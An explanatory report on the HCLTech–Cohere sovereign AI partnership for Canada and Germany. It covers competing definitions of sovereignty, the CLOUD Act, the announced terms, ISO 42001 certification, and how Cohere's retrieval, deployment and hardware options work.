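# The HCLTech and Cohere partnership on sovereign AI in Canada and Germany

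## What sovereign AI means and who the two companies are

On 17 November 2026, HCLTech, an Indian IT services company, and Cohere, a Canadian developer of artificial intelligence (AI), announced that they would build and deliver "sovereign AI" for businesses and governments, first in Canada and Germany. They named no customer and gave no contract value or deployment date, according to EconoTimes' *HCLTech and Cohere Plan Sovereign AI Projects in Canada and Germany* (2026).

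Sovereign AI means, roughly, AI whose data, operation and supply a country or an organisation can control under its own law. People disagree about how much control is required, and large sales now depend on the answer. *Cohere’s European push highlights the rise of AI’s middle powers* (Goldman, 2026) describes a group of countries, including Canada, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea, that want alternatives to American and Chinese technology. Sellers have encouraged them. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) traces much of the term's popularity to the American chip designer Nvidia, whose chief executive told a Paris audience in November 2023 that every country needed to build its own sovereign AI. Sovereign AI sales reportedly bring Nvidia about $30 billion, or 14% of its revenue.

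### The technology in plain words

A large language model ("model" for short) is a program that produces text in response to text. Its developer trains it on an enormous amount of writing, adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the program predicts that writing well. Running the model requires a copy of the weights and enough computing hardware. Anyone without a copy has to send questions, and any confidential material that goes with them, to a company that has one. The usual way to avoid this is private deployment, in which the model runs on the customer's own machines or in a cloud area that no other customer shares.

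A newly installed model has no information about a particular bank's loan files, because the developer never had them. Retrieval supplies that information when an employee asks a question. Search software finds the relevant passages in the bank's documents and gives them to the model, which uses them to answer. This works well enough to be standard practice, but it copies confidential text from the original archive into the search index, the material passed to the model, the answer and often a log of all three. A promise about where data is kept has to cover all of these copies.

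An agent is a model that uses tools, such as search or business software, to carry out a task in several steps. Given an insurance claim, it might look up the policy, compare the claim with the policy's terms and draft a letter, using the result of each step to choose the next. A customer that gives an agent access to its business systems has more reason to care who can alter the agent or turn it off.

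The last term, "systems integrator", is perhaps the most important for this partnership. It means a services company, such as HCLTech, that connects software from several suppliers to a customer's existing systems and often runs the combined system.

### Where the data sits, whose law can reach it, who can stop the system

Vendors sell three different things as sovereignty. Data residency means storing and processing data in the country where the customer or its regulator wants it kept. Jurisdiction is a state's legal power over a company or its data, which can extend well beyond the state's borders. Operational control is the power to run, update, inspect and switch off a system without depending on an outside party.

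A Canadian bank might keep its files in a Toronto data centre owned by an American cloud company and run a model there to search them. This meets the goal of data residency, since no file leaves Ontario. But Balsillie Papers' *Special Report Canadian Data* (2026) explains that the US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities demand data from the company that controls it, wherever the data is stored. The cloud company would have to comply, whatever it had promised the bank about residency. And if it suspended the service, by choice or on its government's orders, the bank would still have its files in Toronto but no working system to search them. Arrangements of this general kind are common, with over 80% of Canadian cloud services relying on foreign infrastructure by the same report's count.

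A cut-off is the less familiar danger and sounded far-fetched until recently. In June 2026 the US government temporarily blocked foreign access to the top models of Anthropic, an American developer. *UK can’t rely on AI that could be switched off* (Stan, 2026) reports that the head of Britain's Alan Turing Institute warned in October that political and commercial pressures could interrupt access to foreign AI, and argued that the country should have some AI it can use without anyone's permission.

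The bank could encrypt its files and keep the keys, which helps a lot with storage but less with AI. The Government of Canada pointed out in a white paper of about 2018 that an application in the cloud has to decrypt data before processing it, which leaves an unencrypted copy there for a while. This applies to a model that reads loan files. Cloud companies have since added hardware protections for data in use, along with customer-held keys. Even so, Meinhardt and colleagues note that Microsoft and Amazon Web Services (AWS) promise European customers to contest suspension orders in court and to pay compensation for unlawful disclosures, and they read these promises as an admission that American law still applies.

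It is unclear how likely anyone is to use that law against a Canadian bank. *Data sovereignty in light of the CLOUD Act*, by the law firm Osler, found no documented case of a foreign government obtaining a Canadian enterprise's data from a cloud service, and stressed that the Act creates no new surveillance powers. However, a Microsoft legal director told the French Senate that the company could be forced to hand over data wherever it was stored, according to National Magazine's *Canada’s uncertain digital future*. The lack of documented cases is only moderately reassuring because, as the Canadian white paper notes, some American orders forbid the provider to tell the customer.

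If the bank moved the model onto its own machines, it would no longer need the cloud company, but it would still need a licence for the model, someone to update it, and chips, which almost certainly come from abroad. Kazakhstan waited a long time for its first supercomputer because of American export controls on Nvidia's products.

### What the competing definitions ask of a supplier

*The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) traces the idea that sovereignty means control over the location and flow of data back to "Internet sovereignty", a phrase the Chinese government used in a 2010 white paper. This version of sovereignty is still the easiest to sell, because buyers can check where a data centre is.

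*AI Sovereignty's Definitional Dilemma* (2026), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), also notes that states and companies use "sovereignty" to mean different things. For states, the hard version requires every component to be domestic, while the softer one requires the government to keep some strategic control over its dependence on others. Most countries can't achieve the hard version, and the softer one can give a false sense of security because the vendor may keep the real leverage. Companies mostly mean operational control: running AI on their own premises, avoiding lock-in to one vendor, and controlling the data and models themselves. A company can have this control without contributing to national sovereignty. For example, a Canadian bank that ran a Chinese model on its own premises would have a great deal of control over its system but would have done nothing for Canada's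 AI industry.

The Canadian government has offered several definitions, some stricter than others. Shared Services Canada's *Question Period Note* (2026), a February briefing for the federal IT agency's minister, divides digital sovereignty into three parts: data should stay under Canadian jurisdiction and control; the government should control how it deploys its digital services, without relying on foreign entities or facing interference from them; and it should be able to choose technology without depending too heavily on monopolists or foreign-controlled vendors. A supplier would therefore have to keep data clear of foreign legal demands, give the customer control of the system, and be replaceable. A Canadian developer can at least argue that it meets these requirements, but an Indian company that ran the system day to day would, on the plain wording, be a foreign entity.

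A Treasury Board white paper from the autumn of 2025 went further, concluding that Ottawa can keep full legal control only by delivering a service itself or by using providers that operate completely under Canadian jurisdiction, according to CFJC Today (2025). Few technology companies of any size could meet that condition, and the paper added that even using a Canadian supplier does not guarantee protection from foreign courts. The Government of Canada's 2026 strategy, *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, is much looser. It promises "safe, reliable, and sovereign AI", but Excess Copyright's blog post *Canada’s AI Supposed Strategy* (2026) criticizes it for never defining "sovereign", technically or legally. Companies will have to look in individual contracts to find out what the word obliges them to do.

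Britain is not one of the partnership's markets, but its government has defined sovereign capability in AI for Parliament. Kendall (2025), then the technology secretary, told a Commons committee in writing that it meant domestic infrastructure for developing and deploying AI, and British companies able to grow and compete with incumbents. This definition depends on the supplier's nationality and the location of its computers, and barely covers what the customer can control. The government's own advisers preferred a looser definition. EconoTimes' *Council for Science and Technology Urges UK AI Sovereignty Plan* (2026) gives it as enough influence over AI to meet national goals, capture value and stay resilient under pressure, while keeping trusted access to leading models. A foreign supplier could qualify under this definition if the country could cope with losing that supplier.

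Meinhardt and colleagues surveyed the flagship sovereignty products of Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, AWS and OpenAI and concluded that these increase domestic control in places, but often "reconfigure, rather than eliminate, dependence" on the seller. Smaller companies' products also mostly rely on foreign technology. Meinhardt and colleagues recommend that customers stop treating sovereignty as a goal in itself and buy whatever widens their choices without cutting them off from the best models. This is a demanding standard for a supplier, which would have to show that a customer could move its documents, search index and agents' connections to a different model and keep working during the move. Brookings' *Is AI sovereignty possible?* (2026) warns of the opposite error, in which sovereignty becomes a cover for protectionism and governments pay to duplicate what already exists.

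The HCLTech and Cohere announcement is closest to the companies' sense of "sovereign". EconoTimes reports that systems are expected to run in environments that fit each customer's choices and obligations on residency, security and regulation. The meaning of sovereignty therefore depends on what the customer requires, and a customer that requires only data residency may well get nothing more.

### Cohere and HCLTech

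Cohere is a Toronto company that sells AI models and related software to businesses and governments. Aidan Gomez, Nick Frosst and Ivan Zhang, all former computer science students at the University of Toronto, founded it (University of Toronto, *AI company Cohere, founded by U of T alumni*, 2026). Its main products are Command, a family of text-generating models, and North, a workplace platform for agents, search and automation. The company is private and partly funded by investors. Potter (2026), in *Ottawa’s $1.6 billion stake in Cohere*, reports a financing round that Cohere expects could reach $7 billion, with the Canadian government among the investors. A merger with the developer Aleph Alpha ties Cohere to Germany. In a text published as Deccan Chronicle's *HCLTech and Cohere Partner to Build and Deliver Sovereign AI* (2026), the partners call Cohere "a leading provider of sovereign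 AI for governments and regulated industries". The wording is promotional, but it does describe the market Cohere has chosen.

HCLTech, based in Noida, outside Delhi, is a much larger and older business than Cohere. It sells engineering, cloud and software services to banks, manufacturers, hospitals, telephone companies, retailers and public bodies. HCLTech put its revenue for the twelve months to December 2025 at $14.5 billion, and it employs more than 226,300 people in 60 countries, according to InvestyWise's *HCLTech Recognized as a Leader in IDC MarketScape for Canadian AI Services*. It has worked in Canada for over 16 years. When it opened an office in Calgary, it said it had centres in Mississauga, Moncton and Vancouver and more than 50 major Canadian enterprises as clients. In Germany, it became a launch partner in March 2026 for a European "sovereign cloud" that AWS, an American company,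 has built in Brandenburg, according to PSU Connect's *HCLTech Becomes Official Launch Partner for AWS European Sovereign Cloud* (2026). HCLTech installs what clients ask for and is not committed to a single view of sovereignty.

### Why a model developer needs an integrator

To turn a model on a server into a working system for an insurance company, someone has to connect the company's records, which may include claims in one database, policies in another, and thirty years of correspondence in an unsorted scanned archive. Someone also has to carry over the existing access rights so that the system does not show clerks files they are not allowed to open. The insurer will want tests against old claims whose correct outcome it knows, records that an auditor can follow, staff training, and someone to call when the system fails. Most of this work is specific to one customer and does not shrink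 much for the next.

A developer that spends its money on training models would struggle to staff such projects across two countries. It would also need approval as a new supplier, which large regulated organisations take a long time to give. An integrator that already maintains their systems has that approval, knows the archive and has people on site. HCLTech, as the integrator, also benefits because it can offer Cohere's models and avoid the expense of training a competitive one from scratch.

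HCLTech has described the same role when working with other suppliers. In Amazon's *HCLTech signs strategic collaboration agreement with AWS* (2025), HCLTech's head of financial services said clients need a trusted partner throughout a modernisation project. Cohere also has other routes to market. HCLTech is one of several preferred global integrators it has chosen for Canada and Germany, and in September 2026 Cohere announced a joint effort with the Canadian software company OpenText to reach governments and regulated industries (TechNX, *OpenText, Cohere to bring AI to governments, regulated industries*, 2026).

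A system described as "sovereign" may still depend on a foreign company to run it. An integrator's engineers often need administrator access to the systems they look after. The Treasury Board paper warned that providers must follow the laws of every country in which they operate, and HCLTech has staff in 60. If the Toronto bank dropped its American cloud company, moved Cohere's model onto its own machines and then hired HCLTech to run it, it would have replaced one foreign company with another. Whether that matters depends on where the engineers work, whether they can see the bank's files or only the systems that hold them, and whether the bank's own staff could keep the system running if HCLTech left, all of which a contract can settle.

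## The agreement of November 2026

HCLTech and Cohere have announced their agreement but have not published its text. The announcement clearly identifies where the partners want to sell but gives few of the details a customer would need before buying.

### What the companies announced

EconoTimes reports that Cohere has selected HCLTech as one of its preferred global systems integrators for Canada and Germany. In the industry, a "global systems integrator" is one large enough to serve multinational clients, so "global" describes HCLTech, while its preferred status covers only the two countries. The companies hope to expand the partnership worldwide.

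The companies plan to start with insurance, financial services and manufacturing. This is a slightly odd list for a partnership that offers sovereign AI to "enterprises and governments", since none of the three is a government sector. Some public bodies could still qualify, such as the provincial insurers that cover drivers in British Columbia and Saskatchewan, or Germany's public savings banks. But the initial list leaves out government departments, which tend to be the strictest about sovereignty.

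Cohere is to contribute its models and its platform, including North. HCLTech is to contribute professional services and "AI capabilities", which could mean anything from a finished software platform to a team of engineers. Other integrators have been more specific about their roles. In July 2026, the American IT services company Cognizant announced a similar partnership with Domyn, an Italian AI developer, for Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Domyn would supply models that run on a client's own premises or in a private cloud, and Cognizant would train them into smaller models for particular industries and build the agents.

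HCLTech and Cohere say their planned products will combine "precise, risk-aware retrieval and reasoning with domain-adapted models", in the text that Deccan Chronicle carried. "Risk-aware retrieval" is not a standard technical term. It might mean search that respects each employee's access rights, or search that warns the user when the documents only weakly support an answer. These are different features, and an insurer would probably want both.

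"Domain-adapted" is a more familiar term, but a loose one. A developer can adapt a model to insurance by training it further on insurance documents, which changes the weights. Some sellers would also call it adaptation to leave the weights alone and give the model better instructions and a good search index. The difference affects how much control the customer has. If a bank's own files help to produce new weights, the bank will want to know who owns them and whether it can keep them if it stops paying. If the adaptation consists of instructions and an index, the bank can more easily take them to another supplier.

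The listed applications include reviewing insurance claims, analysing sensitive financial information and finding technical documents. Phil Blunsom, Cohere's chief technology officer, said organisations "shouldn't have to choose between the benefits of AI and control over their data". He was talking only about data, so a customer worried about having its access cut off would have to raise that separately.

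### How the agreement became public

EconoTimes found a reference to a signed partnership with Cohere, focused on Canada and Germany, in the transcript of HCLTech's earnings call of 12 October. The companies therefore signed at least five weeks before the announcement. They may well have signed during the quarter that the call covered, which ended on 30 September, although executives also use these calls to mention newer deals.

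The announcement of 17 November added the three sectors and the technical outline. HCLTech (2026) issued a German version shortly after midnight, Central European time, under the heading "Joint Venture/Vertrag" (joint venture or contract), a standard category that the news service distributing it uses for both kinds of deal. Nothing in the reported terms suggests that the companies have set up a joint venture, which would normally mean a new company with shared ownership.

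Neither company appears to have announced anything further about the partnership by early December. Under three weeks is too short a silence to infer much from, since banks and insurers often take many months to approve a system that touches customer files, and a supplier usually needs the customer's permission before naming it. The absence of a named customer in the announcement, five weeks after the call, is perhaps a little more informative. The companies used the announcement to say what they planned to build, and they would probably have mentioned a customer if they already had one willing to appear in public.

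### What the companies left out

EconoTimes notes that the companies did not disclose customers' names, the contract value, implementation costs, deployment dates or the signing date.

The missing contract value is the least surprising of these. Agreements between a developer and an integrator often set out how the two will work together and leave the money to later contracts with customers, so there may be no value to disclose. One also cannot infer much from HCLTech's decision not to give an estimate. Its revenue was $14.7 billion in the year to March 2026, so even a respectable start of $20 million a year from work on Cohere's products would be about 0.14% of that.

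Implementation costs matter more to a buyer. For a private deployment, the buyer pays for computing, the integrator's work and maintenance as well as the model licence. Without even a rough range for the total, an insurer can't tell whether the sovereign version costs slightly more than an ordinary subscription to an American model or several times as much.

Without deployment dates, it is hard to tell how much of the product exists. Cohere already sells its models and North, and HCLTech already sells integration. The industry-specific systems that would combine them are still planned, and the companies have not shown a working example.

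The reported terms do not address exclusivity either, but the companies' other dealings show that neither has given the other general exclusivity. Cohere has other preferred integrators and works with OpenText. In October it also formed an alliance with the consulting and accounting firm PwC that started in Canada, according to Stan (2026), in *PwC and Cohere form an enterprise AI alliance, launching first in Canada*. HCLTech sells other developers' models and is a launch partner for AWS's sovereign cloud in Germany. The agreement could still include narrower exclusivity, such as a promise that Cohere will not build the same insurance product with a competing integrator.

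The reported terms also leave open three questions that affect sovereignty: whether the customer would sign with HCLTech, Cohere or both, where HCLTech's engineers would work, and what they could see. The choice of signatory affects whom the customer can sue and under which country's law. The partners may intend to decide these points customer by customer. That would be reasonable, since a car-parts manufacturer has different needs from a bank, but it would mean that the agreement does not guarantee any particular level of control.

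### What "preferred" commits the companies to

"Preferred partner" has no standard legal meaning. Software companies commonly sort their partners into tiers with flattering names. A preferred integrator typically receives training, technical support, early access to new versions and perhaps a discount or a share of sales from the supplier. In return, the integrator trains some of its staff on the product, markets it jointly with the supplier and includes it in proposals to clients. Both usually remain free to work with competitors.

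Some agreements give "preferred" status more commercial weight. A supplier might promise to offer each new project to the preferred integrator first, or an integrator might promise to recommend the supplier's product wherever it meets the client's needs. The reported terms of this agreement include neither promise. They support the claim that Cohere has given HCLTech a recognised status in two countries and that the companies intend to build products together, but they do not show that Cohere will refer a Canadian insurer to HCLTech or that HCLTech will propose Cohere's model before others.

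Plushcap's summary of another Cohere announcement describes the telephone company Bell Canada as Cohere's "preferred Canadian AI infrastructure provider". That wording suggests Bell is the only preferred provider of its kind in the country, while HCLTech is one of several. HCLTech's status may therefore be the weaker of the two.

HCLTech has such titles from several developers. OpenAI's partner directory lists it as an "Advanced Partner" that serves all countries and industries, which gives customers little information about what either company has promised. HCLTech's "global premier partnership" with Anthropic includes more specific commitments. *HCLTech Sets Up Anthropic Business Unit* (Gandharv, 2026) reports that HCLTech is creating a business unit dedicated to Anthropic, along with a centre that gives customers secure test environments and sends engineers to work alongside them. Outsiders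 can later check whether HCLTech kept these commitments of people and money. The reported terms of the Cohere agreement include nothing comparable. HCLTech may be making similar investments without announcing them, but for now "preferred" is best read as permission and encouragement to sell.

### What the ISO 42001 certificates cover

HCLTech said in the November announcement that both companies hold ISO/IEC 42001 certification. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI, published in 2023 by the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission. The certification is the only evidence of quality in the reported terms that comes from outside the two companies.

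The standard requires an organisation to set up a management system for its AI work, meaning a set of policies, procedures, responsibilities and records. The organisation first decides which parts of its business the system will cover. Senior managers adopt an AI policy and name the people responsible for carrying it out. Staff then assess the risks of the organisation's AI and its possible effects on individuals and society, and choose safeguards. An annex lists 38 controls for this purpose, on subjects such as data quality and the information given to users, and the organisation must justify leaving any out. It must then monitor the results, audit itself regularly and correct what goes wrong.

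An outside auditor usually works in two stages, first reading the documents and then checking whether staff follow them. For an assistant that reviews insurance claims, the auditor might ask for the risk assessment, find out who approved it, and follow one complaint from the customer's letter to the correction. The auditor checks only a sample of such records. A certificate normally lasts three years, with shorter audits in between.

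Suppose the assistant misreads one policy in twenty. The auditor would want evidence that the company had measured this error rate, compared it with a limit it had set for itself, and acted on the result. The auditor does not test the assistant on old claims to measure the rate independently. If the company had decided that one in twenty was acceptable because an employee checks every decision, it could keep using the assistant and keep its certificate. Another certified company might set its limit at one in a thousand. The standard requires both companies to have a defensible process but lets each choose its own limit.

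An ISO 42001 certificate is even less informative about sovereignty, because the standard does not require data to stay in a given country, the supplier to be free of foreign legal demands, or the customer to be able to run the system alone. AWS, for example, has been certified since 2024 but is still subject to the American law that worries Canadian and German buyers.

HCLTech obtained its certificate in July 2026 from Schellman Compliance, an American certification body. HCLTech (2026) says the certificate covers its company-wide AI management system, including support for its AI Force platform, software engineering, IT operations and business process services. Work on Cohere's models could fall under several of these headings. But the certificate predates the announcement by four months, so a customer would be wise to ask HCLTech to confirm in writing that it covers the planned products.

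Vijay Guntur, HCLTech's chief technology officer, called the certificate "independent assurance that AI is governed responsibly". This is fair if "governed" refers to the company's procedures, which an accredited outsider examined. That is better evidence than a company's own word, and a buyer vetting dozens of suppliers can reasonably use the certificate to shorten the list. Schellman's chief executive went further in the same press release, praising HCLTech for setting "a strong example". Companies ordinarily choose and pay their own certifiers, so it makes sense to give this praise less weight than the audit.

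Cohere's certificate is separate and covers whatever part of its own business Cohere put forward. The two certificates together do not certify the joint product. For example, the claims assistant could start to overlook an exclusion in flood policies after HCLTech installs a new version of Cohere's model, even if both companies followed their own procedures. Cohere would have tested the model in general, and HCLTech would have tested the installation. The insurer's contract would have to specify which company is responsible for testing new versions against flood claims.

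## How Cohere's software runs inside a customer's own environment

A customer can install Cohere's main products on its own machines, rent them as a service that Cohere runs, or combine the two.

### The products and how they fit together

Employees work in North, which connects to common business software such as Outlook, Slack, Salesforce and SharePoint, according to Constellation Research's *Cohere North generally available*. It also connects to other programs through the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for giving models access to tools. The current version dates from October 2026. Cohere's *North 2* lists memory, usage limits for each employee and the option of using other developers' models among North's features.

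Command writes the answers. The current model, Command A+, came out in May 2026. Cohere says it accepts images as well as text and works in 48 languages, including every official EU language. It can read up to 128,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, or roughly 300 pages. A bank's archive may run to millions of pages, so the system has to select which ones to give Command.

Cohere sells three smaller models for searching a customer's documents. Parse turns scanned pages into text, Embed turns text into numbers that a computer can compare, and Rerank sorts search results by how well they fit the question. Compass packages all three with an index, access controls and connections to the customer's file storage. Customers can also buy the parts separately, so a company that wants to keep its existing search engine could add only Rerank.

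### One question, step by step

Suppose a loan officer at the Toronto bank asks North, "Can we call in the Hartley loan if the company misses one interest payment?" The answer is in clause 14 of a loan agreement scanned in 2011.

Most of the document processing happens before a user asks a question. Compass collects the bank's documents, and Parse converts each page into text, keeping tables and headings in place. Any mistake at this stage carries through to the answer. If Parse converts "30 days" to "80 days", Command will give the wrong number with a correct-looking reference to the agreement.

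Cohere's *Introducing Parse* (2026) reports that Parse averaged 79.2 out of 100 on ParseBench, a test of document reading. That was higher than specialised products such as Mistral OCR 4 (74.5), but lower than much larger general models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 (84.4). Parse scored 87.0 on tables and 86.6 on faithfulness to the text, but only 64.0 on formatting that changes the meaning, such as strike-throughs. A bank whose lawyers cross out clauses by hand would want to test that carefully. Parse can't yet extract the numbers plotted in a chart, but Cohere plans to add this in the next version.

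Compass then splits the text into passages, and Embed converts each passage into an embedding, a list of up to 2,048 numbers. Embed is trained to give similar lists to passages with similar meanings, so "default on interest" and "misses a payment" should get similar lists even though the phrases share no words. The index stores each list with its passage.

When the officer submits her question, the system must first determine which documents she may open. Compass offers access controls for individual documents. The safest design applies them before the search, so that a forbidden file never reaches Command. These controls can only be as good as the bank's existing access rights. If a folder of salary letters is already open to all staff, good search will make it much easier to find.

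Embed now converts the question into numbers too. Cohere recommends the larger of its two Embed 5 models for the archive and the faster one for questions, which works because both produce comparable lists. The search software can then compare the question's list, q, with each passage's list, p, using cosine similarity, one of three measures that Embed supports:

similarity(q, p) = (q · p) ÷ (‖q‖ × ‖p‖)

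The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results. The bottom multiplies their lengths, where the length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. A result of 1 means the lists point in the same direction, and 0 means they have nothing in common.

With three numbers in each list instead of 2,048, the question might be (1, 2, 2) and clause 14 might be (2, 1, 2). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives 1×2 + 2×1 + 2×2 = 8. Both lists have length √(1² + 2² + 2²) = 3, so the similarity is 8 ÷ (3 × 3), or about 0.89. A passage about Hartley's insurance, at (2, 2, −1), has a similarity of 4 ÷ 9, or about 0.44, so clause 14 ranks higher.

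Embeddings capture meaning well but are often poor at matching exact strings, such as a loan number. Compass therefore uses hybrid search, which combines embedding comparison with keyword matching.

The search might return fifty candidates, some of them wrong. Embed processed clause 14 before the officer asked her question, so it could capture only the clause's general meaning, and a passage about missed payments on household mortgages might score just as well. Rerank processes the question and each candidate together, which is slower but better at separating relevant passages from irrelevant ones, and gives each candidate a score between 0 and 1. Cohere suggests setting a minimum score. If no candidate reaches it, the system searches again or answers "I don't know". This is probably the existing feature closest to the "risk-aware retrieval" in the November announcement.

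North passes the best passages to Command, which writes an answer that cites them. The officer can open clause 14 and check the answer against it. She would notice if the answer misread the clause, but she might not learn that a 2019 amendment had replaced it. If the search missed the amendment, the answer would be wrong even though its citation was accurate. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that North can show the query it used for answers that come from a database.

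Finally, North keeps audit trails for the content it generates, according to *Cohere launches North for secure AI agent deployment* (Çelebi, 2025). To reconstruct a bad answer later, the bank would need a log of the question, the passages, the model version and the answer. That log needs the same protection as the loan files.

### Where the software can run

The steps are the same wherever the software runs, but the division of control varies a lot.

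| Option | Model weights | Keys to the text | Logs of questions and answers | Administrator access | What leaves the customer's boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared service | Cohere | Cohere | Cohere, normally for 30 days | Cohere | Questions and the passages sent with them |
| Model Vault, standard | Cohere | Cohere | None kept by default | Cohere | Questions and the passages sent with them |
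| Model Vault, encrypted | Cohere | Protected hardware that Cohere can't read | None kept by default | Cohere, without access to the text | The same, encrypted, plus readable traffic data |
| Private cloud area | Customer's copy | Customer, or the cloud company if the customer lets it | Customer | Customer, on machines the cloud company controls | Everything goes to the cloud company's machines; Cohere may get usage data |
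| Own machines, online | Customer's copy | Customer | Customer | Customer | Download requests, and perhaps usage data |
| Own machines, offline | Customer's copy | Customer | Customer | Customer | Nothing over a network |

The shared service is the simplest and least private option. Cohere promises in its *Enterprise Data Commitments* to delete logged questions and answers after 30 days, with exceptions for legal requirements, contracts and suspected misuse. Customers can opt out of letting Cohere train on their text, and some can get approval for no logging. The service does not include North or Compass, according to Cohere's *Deployment Options*, so a bank using it would have to build or buy its own application.

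Model Vault gives each customer dedicated computing that Cohere manages. The customer chooses to host it in the United States, the European Union or Canada, and Cohere keeps no questions or answers by default, according to its *Model Vault Overview*. Vaults in the EU serve only watermarked text models, whose output carries a hidden pattern that software can detect. The standard vault encrypts text in transit and in storage but not while the model is working on it, a weakness the Canadian government described in its white paper. Cohere's *Trust Center* lists Google Cloud as an infrastructure provider. If Google's machines host the Canadian vaults, the Toronto bank is again relying on an American cloud company.

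The encrypted vault is designed to address this problem by running the model inside a protected area of the processor and graphics chip, whose memory the machine's owner can't read. Before the bank sends anything, the hardware produces a signed fingerprint of the software inside. A program on the bank's side compares that fingerprint with the approved one and connects only if they match. It then encrypts the question so that only the protected area can decrypt it.

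Cohere says in its *Frequently Asked Questions About Model Vault Encrypted* that if a court ordered it to hand over a customer's questions, it would have no readable text to produce, because the keys never leave the protected hardware and it stores nothing. This is a much better answer than a promise to fight the order in court, but it depends on the hardware working as designed. Cohere's *Security Model* lists the remaining risks: subtle leaks from the chips, attacks by someone with physical access, visible traffic patterns, and the operator's power to stop the system. Encryption therefore protects the bank from disclosure, but the operator can still cut off its service.

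The encrypted vault is also of little use to the partnership so far. It is in beta and runs only in the United States, with Canada and the EU "coming soon". Cohere's *Supported Models* lists the search models and some text models from other developers, but not Command.

In a private deployment, Cohere gives the customer a licence key and a list of containers, which are packages holding a model and the software that runs it. The customer opens its firewall to a download service run by Replicated, an American software-distribution company, and copies the containers to its own storage. If the site is offline, or "air-gapped", staff then carry the copies to it, as Cohere's *Deploying Models in Private Environments* describes. Cohere's *Private Deployment Usage* explains that the customer's programs call the model at the customer's own address and leave the field for a Cohere key blank. Day-to-day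 questions therefore don't have to pass through Cohere.

The same containers can run in a private area of a commercial cloud. Cohere's *Private Deployment Overview* calls the protection there "similar yet somewhat less rigorous", which seems fair, since the cloud company still controls the physical machines. Cohere supports any cloud with suitable hardware, so a German customer could choose a domestic one such as STACKIT.

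Customers can also split the system, keeping North and the documents in their own environment and running only the model in a vault. Cohere's *Model Vault with North* presents this as a standard arrangement. It saves the customer from buying expensive chips, but the passages most relevant to each question, such as clause 14 for the Hartley question, still leave the customer's premises. A bank should be wary of a supplier who describes this arrangement as keeping all data on the premises.

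### How much hardware a private deployment needs

A model has to fit in the memory of the chips that run it, usually graphics processing units (GPUs). The memory for the weights follows from a simple formula:

memory in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Command A+ has 218 billion parameters, also called weights. At 16 bits each, a common precision for a finished model, the weights take 218 billion × 16 ÷ 8 = 436 billion bytes, or 436 gigabytes (GB), since a byte is 8 bits. Rounding each weight to 4 bits reduces this to 109 GB.

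Nvidia's H100 GPU has 80 GB of memory, so the weights alone would need two H100s at 4 bits and six at 16. Cohere says the 4-bit version needs at least two H100s or one of Nvidia's newer B200s. Cohere's *Embed 5 and Rerank 5 Are Now Available on OpenRouter*, a page of release notes, also covers a translation model with the same number of parameters, for which the company suggests eight H100s at 16 bits. The memory requirement may explain why Command is missing from the encrypted vault, where every model has to run on a single H100.

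Command A+ is a "mixture of experts" model, which means it uses only about 25 billion of its parameters to produce each token. This makes it faster and cheaper to run, but it does not reduce the memory needed, because the next token may need different parameters.

The model also needs memory while it runs, because it stores intermediate results for every token in a conversation to avoid recomputing them. Two H100s have about 51 GB left after loading the 4-bit weights. If each token took 0.1 MB, which is plausible but varies with the design, a request that filled the 128,000-token limit would take 12.8 GB, and the two chips could handle three such requests at once. A more typical request of 4,000 tokens would take 0.4 GB, so around a hundred might fit.

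The search models (Embed 5 Pro, Rerank 5 Pro and Parse) have about 6.7 billion parameters between them, so they add only about 13.4 GB at 16 bits. The minimum of two H100s is therefore realistic for a trial or a small department. A bank that used the system every day would want a second set of GPUs in case the first failed, a third for testing new versions, and more for busy times. It should also test the system at the precision it plans to use, since rounding the weights can introduce errors.

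### How capable Command is

Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, combines several tests into an Intelligence Index. Command A+ scored just under 37 on this index when it was released in May 2026, according to The Decoder's *Cohere open sources its strongest model yet*. This put it roughly level with Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku, Google's Gemma 4 31B and Mistral Medium 3.5.

These are respectable models, but none was its developer's attempt to build the best model in the world. Claude 4.5 Haiku was a small, inexpensive model from the previous year. Gemma 4 31B is perhaps the less flattering comparison for Command, because its weights can also be downloaded and it has about a seventh as many parameters. At 16 bits it needs 62 GB, which fits on one H100. A customer choosing only on general ability per gigabyte would have little reason to pick Command.

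The best closed models were already well ahead of Command A+ in May. The developers of the best closed and open-weight models have since released stronger ones, while Cohere's release notes list no newer Command model through November. The gap at the end of 2026 is therefore probably larger than when Artificial Analysis tested Command A+.

How much this matters depends on the task. To answer the Hartley question, Command has to read a few paragraphs and state what they provide. Most of the difficulty is finding the right paragraphs, and a better writing model can't make up for a missing amendment. Summaries, translations and routine letters are similar, and a customer might well never notice the gap in them.

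Accuracy matters more for agents because their mistakes accumulate. If a task has twenty steps and one uncorrected mistake ruins it, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish correctly about 82% of the time. At 95% per step, it will succeed only 36% of the time. A difference in accuracy that looks small in a demonstration can therefore determine whether the agent saves any work.

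Command A+ does much better on some agent tasks than others. The Decoder reports that it scored 85% on τ²-Bench Telecom, in which an agent helps simulated telephone customers using set tools and rules, but 25% on Terminal-Bench Hard, which sets difficult command-line tasks. Its predecessor scored 37% and 3%, respectively. A bank might reasonably try Command A+ on a well-defined procedure with a limited set of tools, but should be much more cautious about asking it to repair old software or investigate an unusual set of accounts.

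Cohere responds by letting customers use models other than Command. North 2 accepts them, and Model Vault now hosts open-weight models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Google, OpenAI, Mistral and others. The bank could keep Command for routine questions and send difficult ones to a stronger model. If that model were closed, the bank couldn't get a copy of the weights, so it would have to send its text to the developer or a cloud company. A stronger open-weight model would avoid this, but it might need more hardware, and a Chinese model would be harder to justify to the regulator.

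### What the customer still depends on

When Cohere's software runs on a customer's own premises, the location of the data is about as certain as it can be. Cohere's *Private deployments* says the company has "zero access to the data you process", and the way the software works supports this, provided nobody gives Cohere's staff a login. Cohere's broader claim of "complete data sovereignty" is also defensible, but only for the data, because the rest of the system still depends on other companies.

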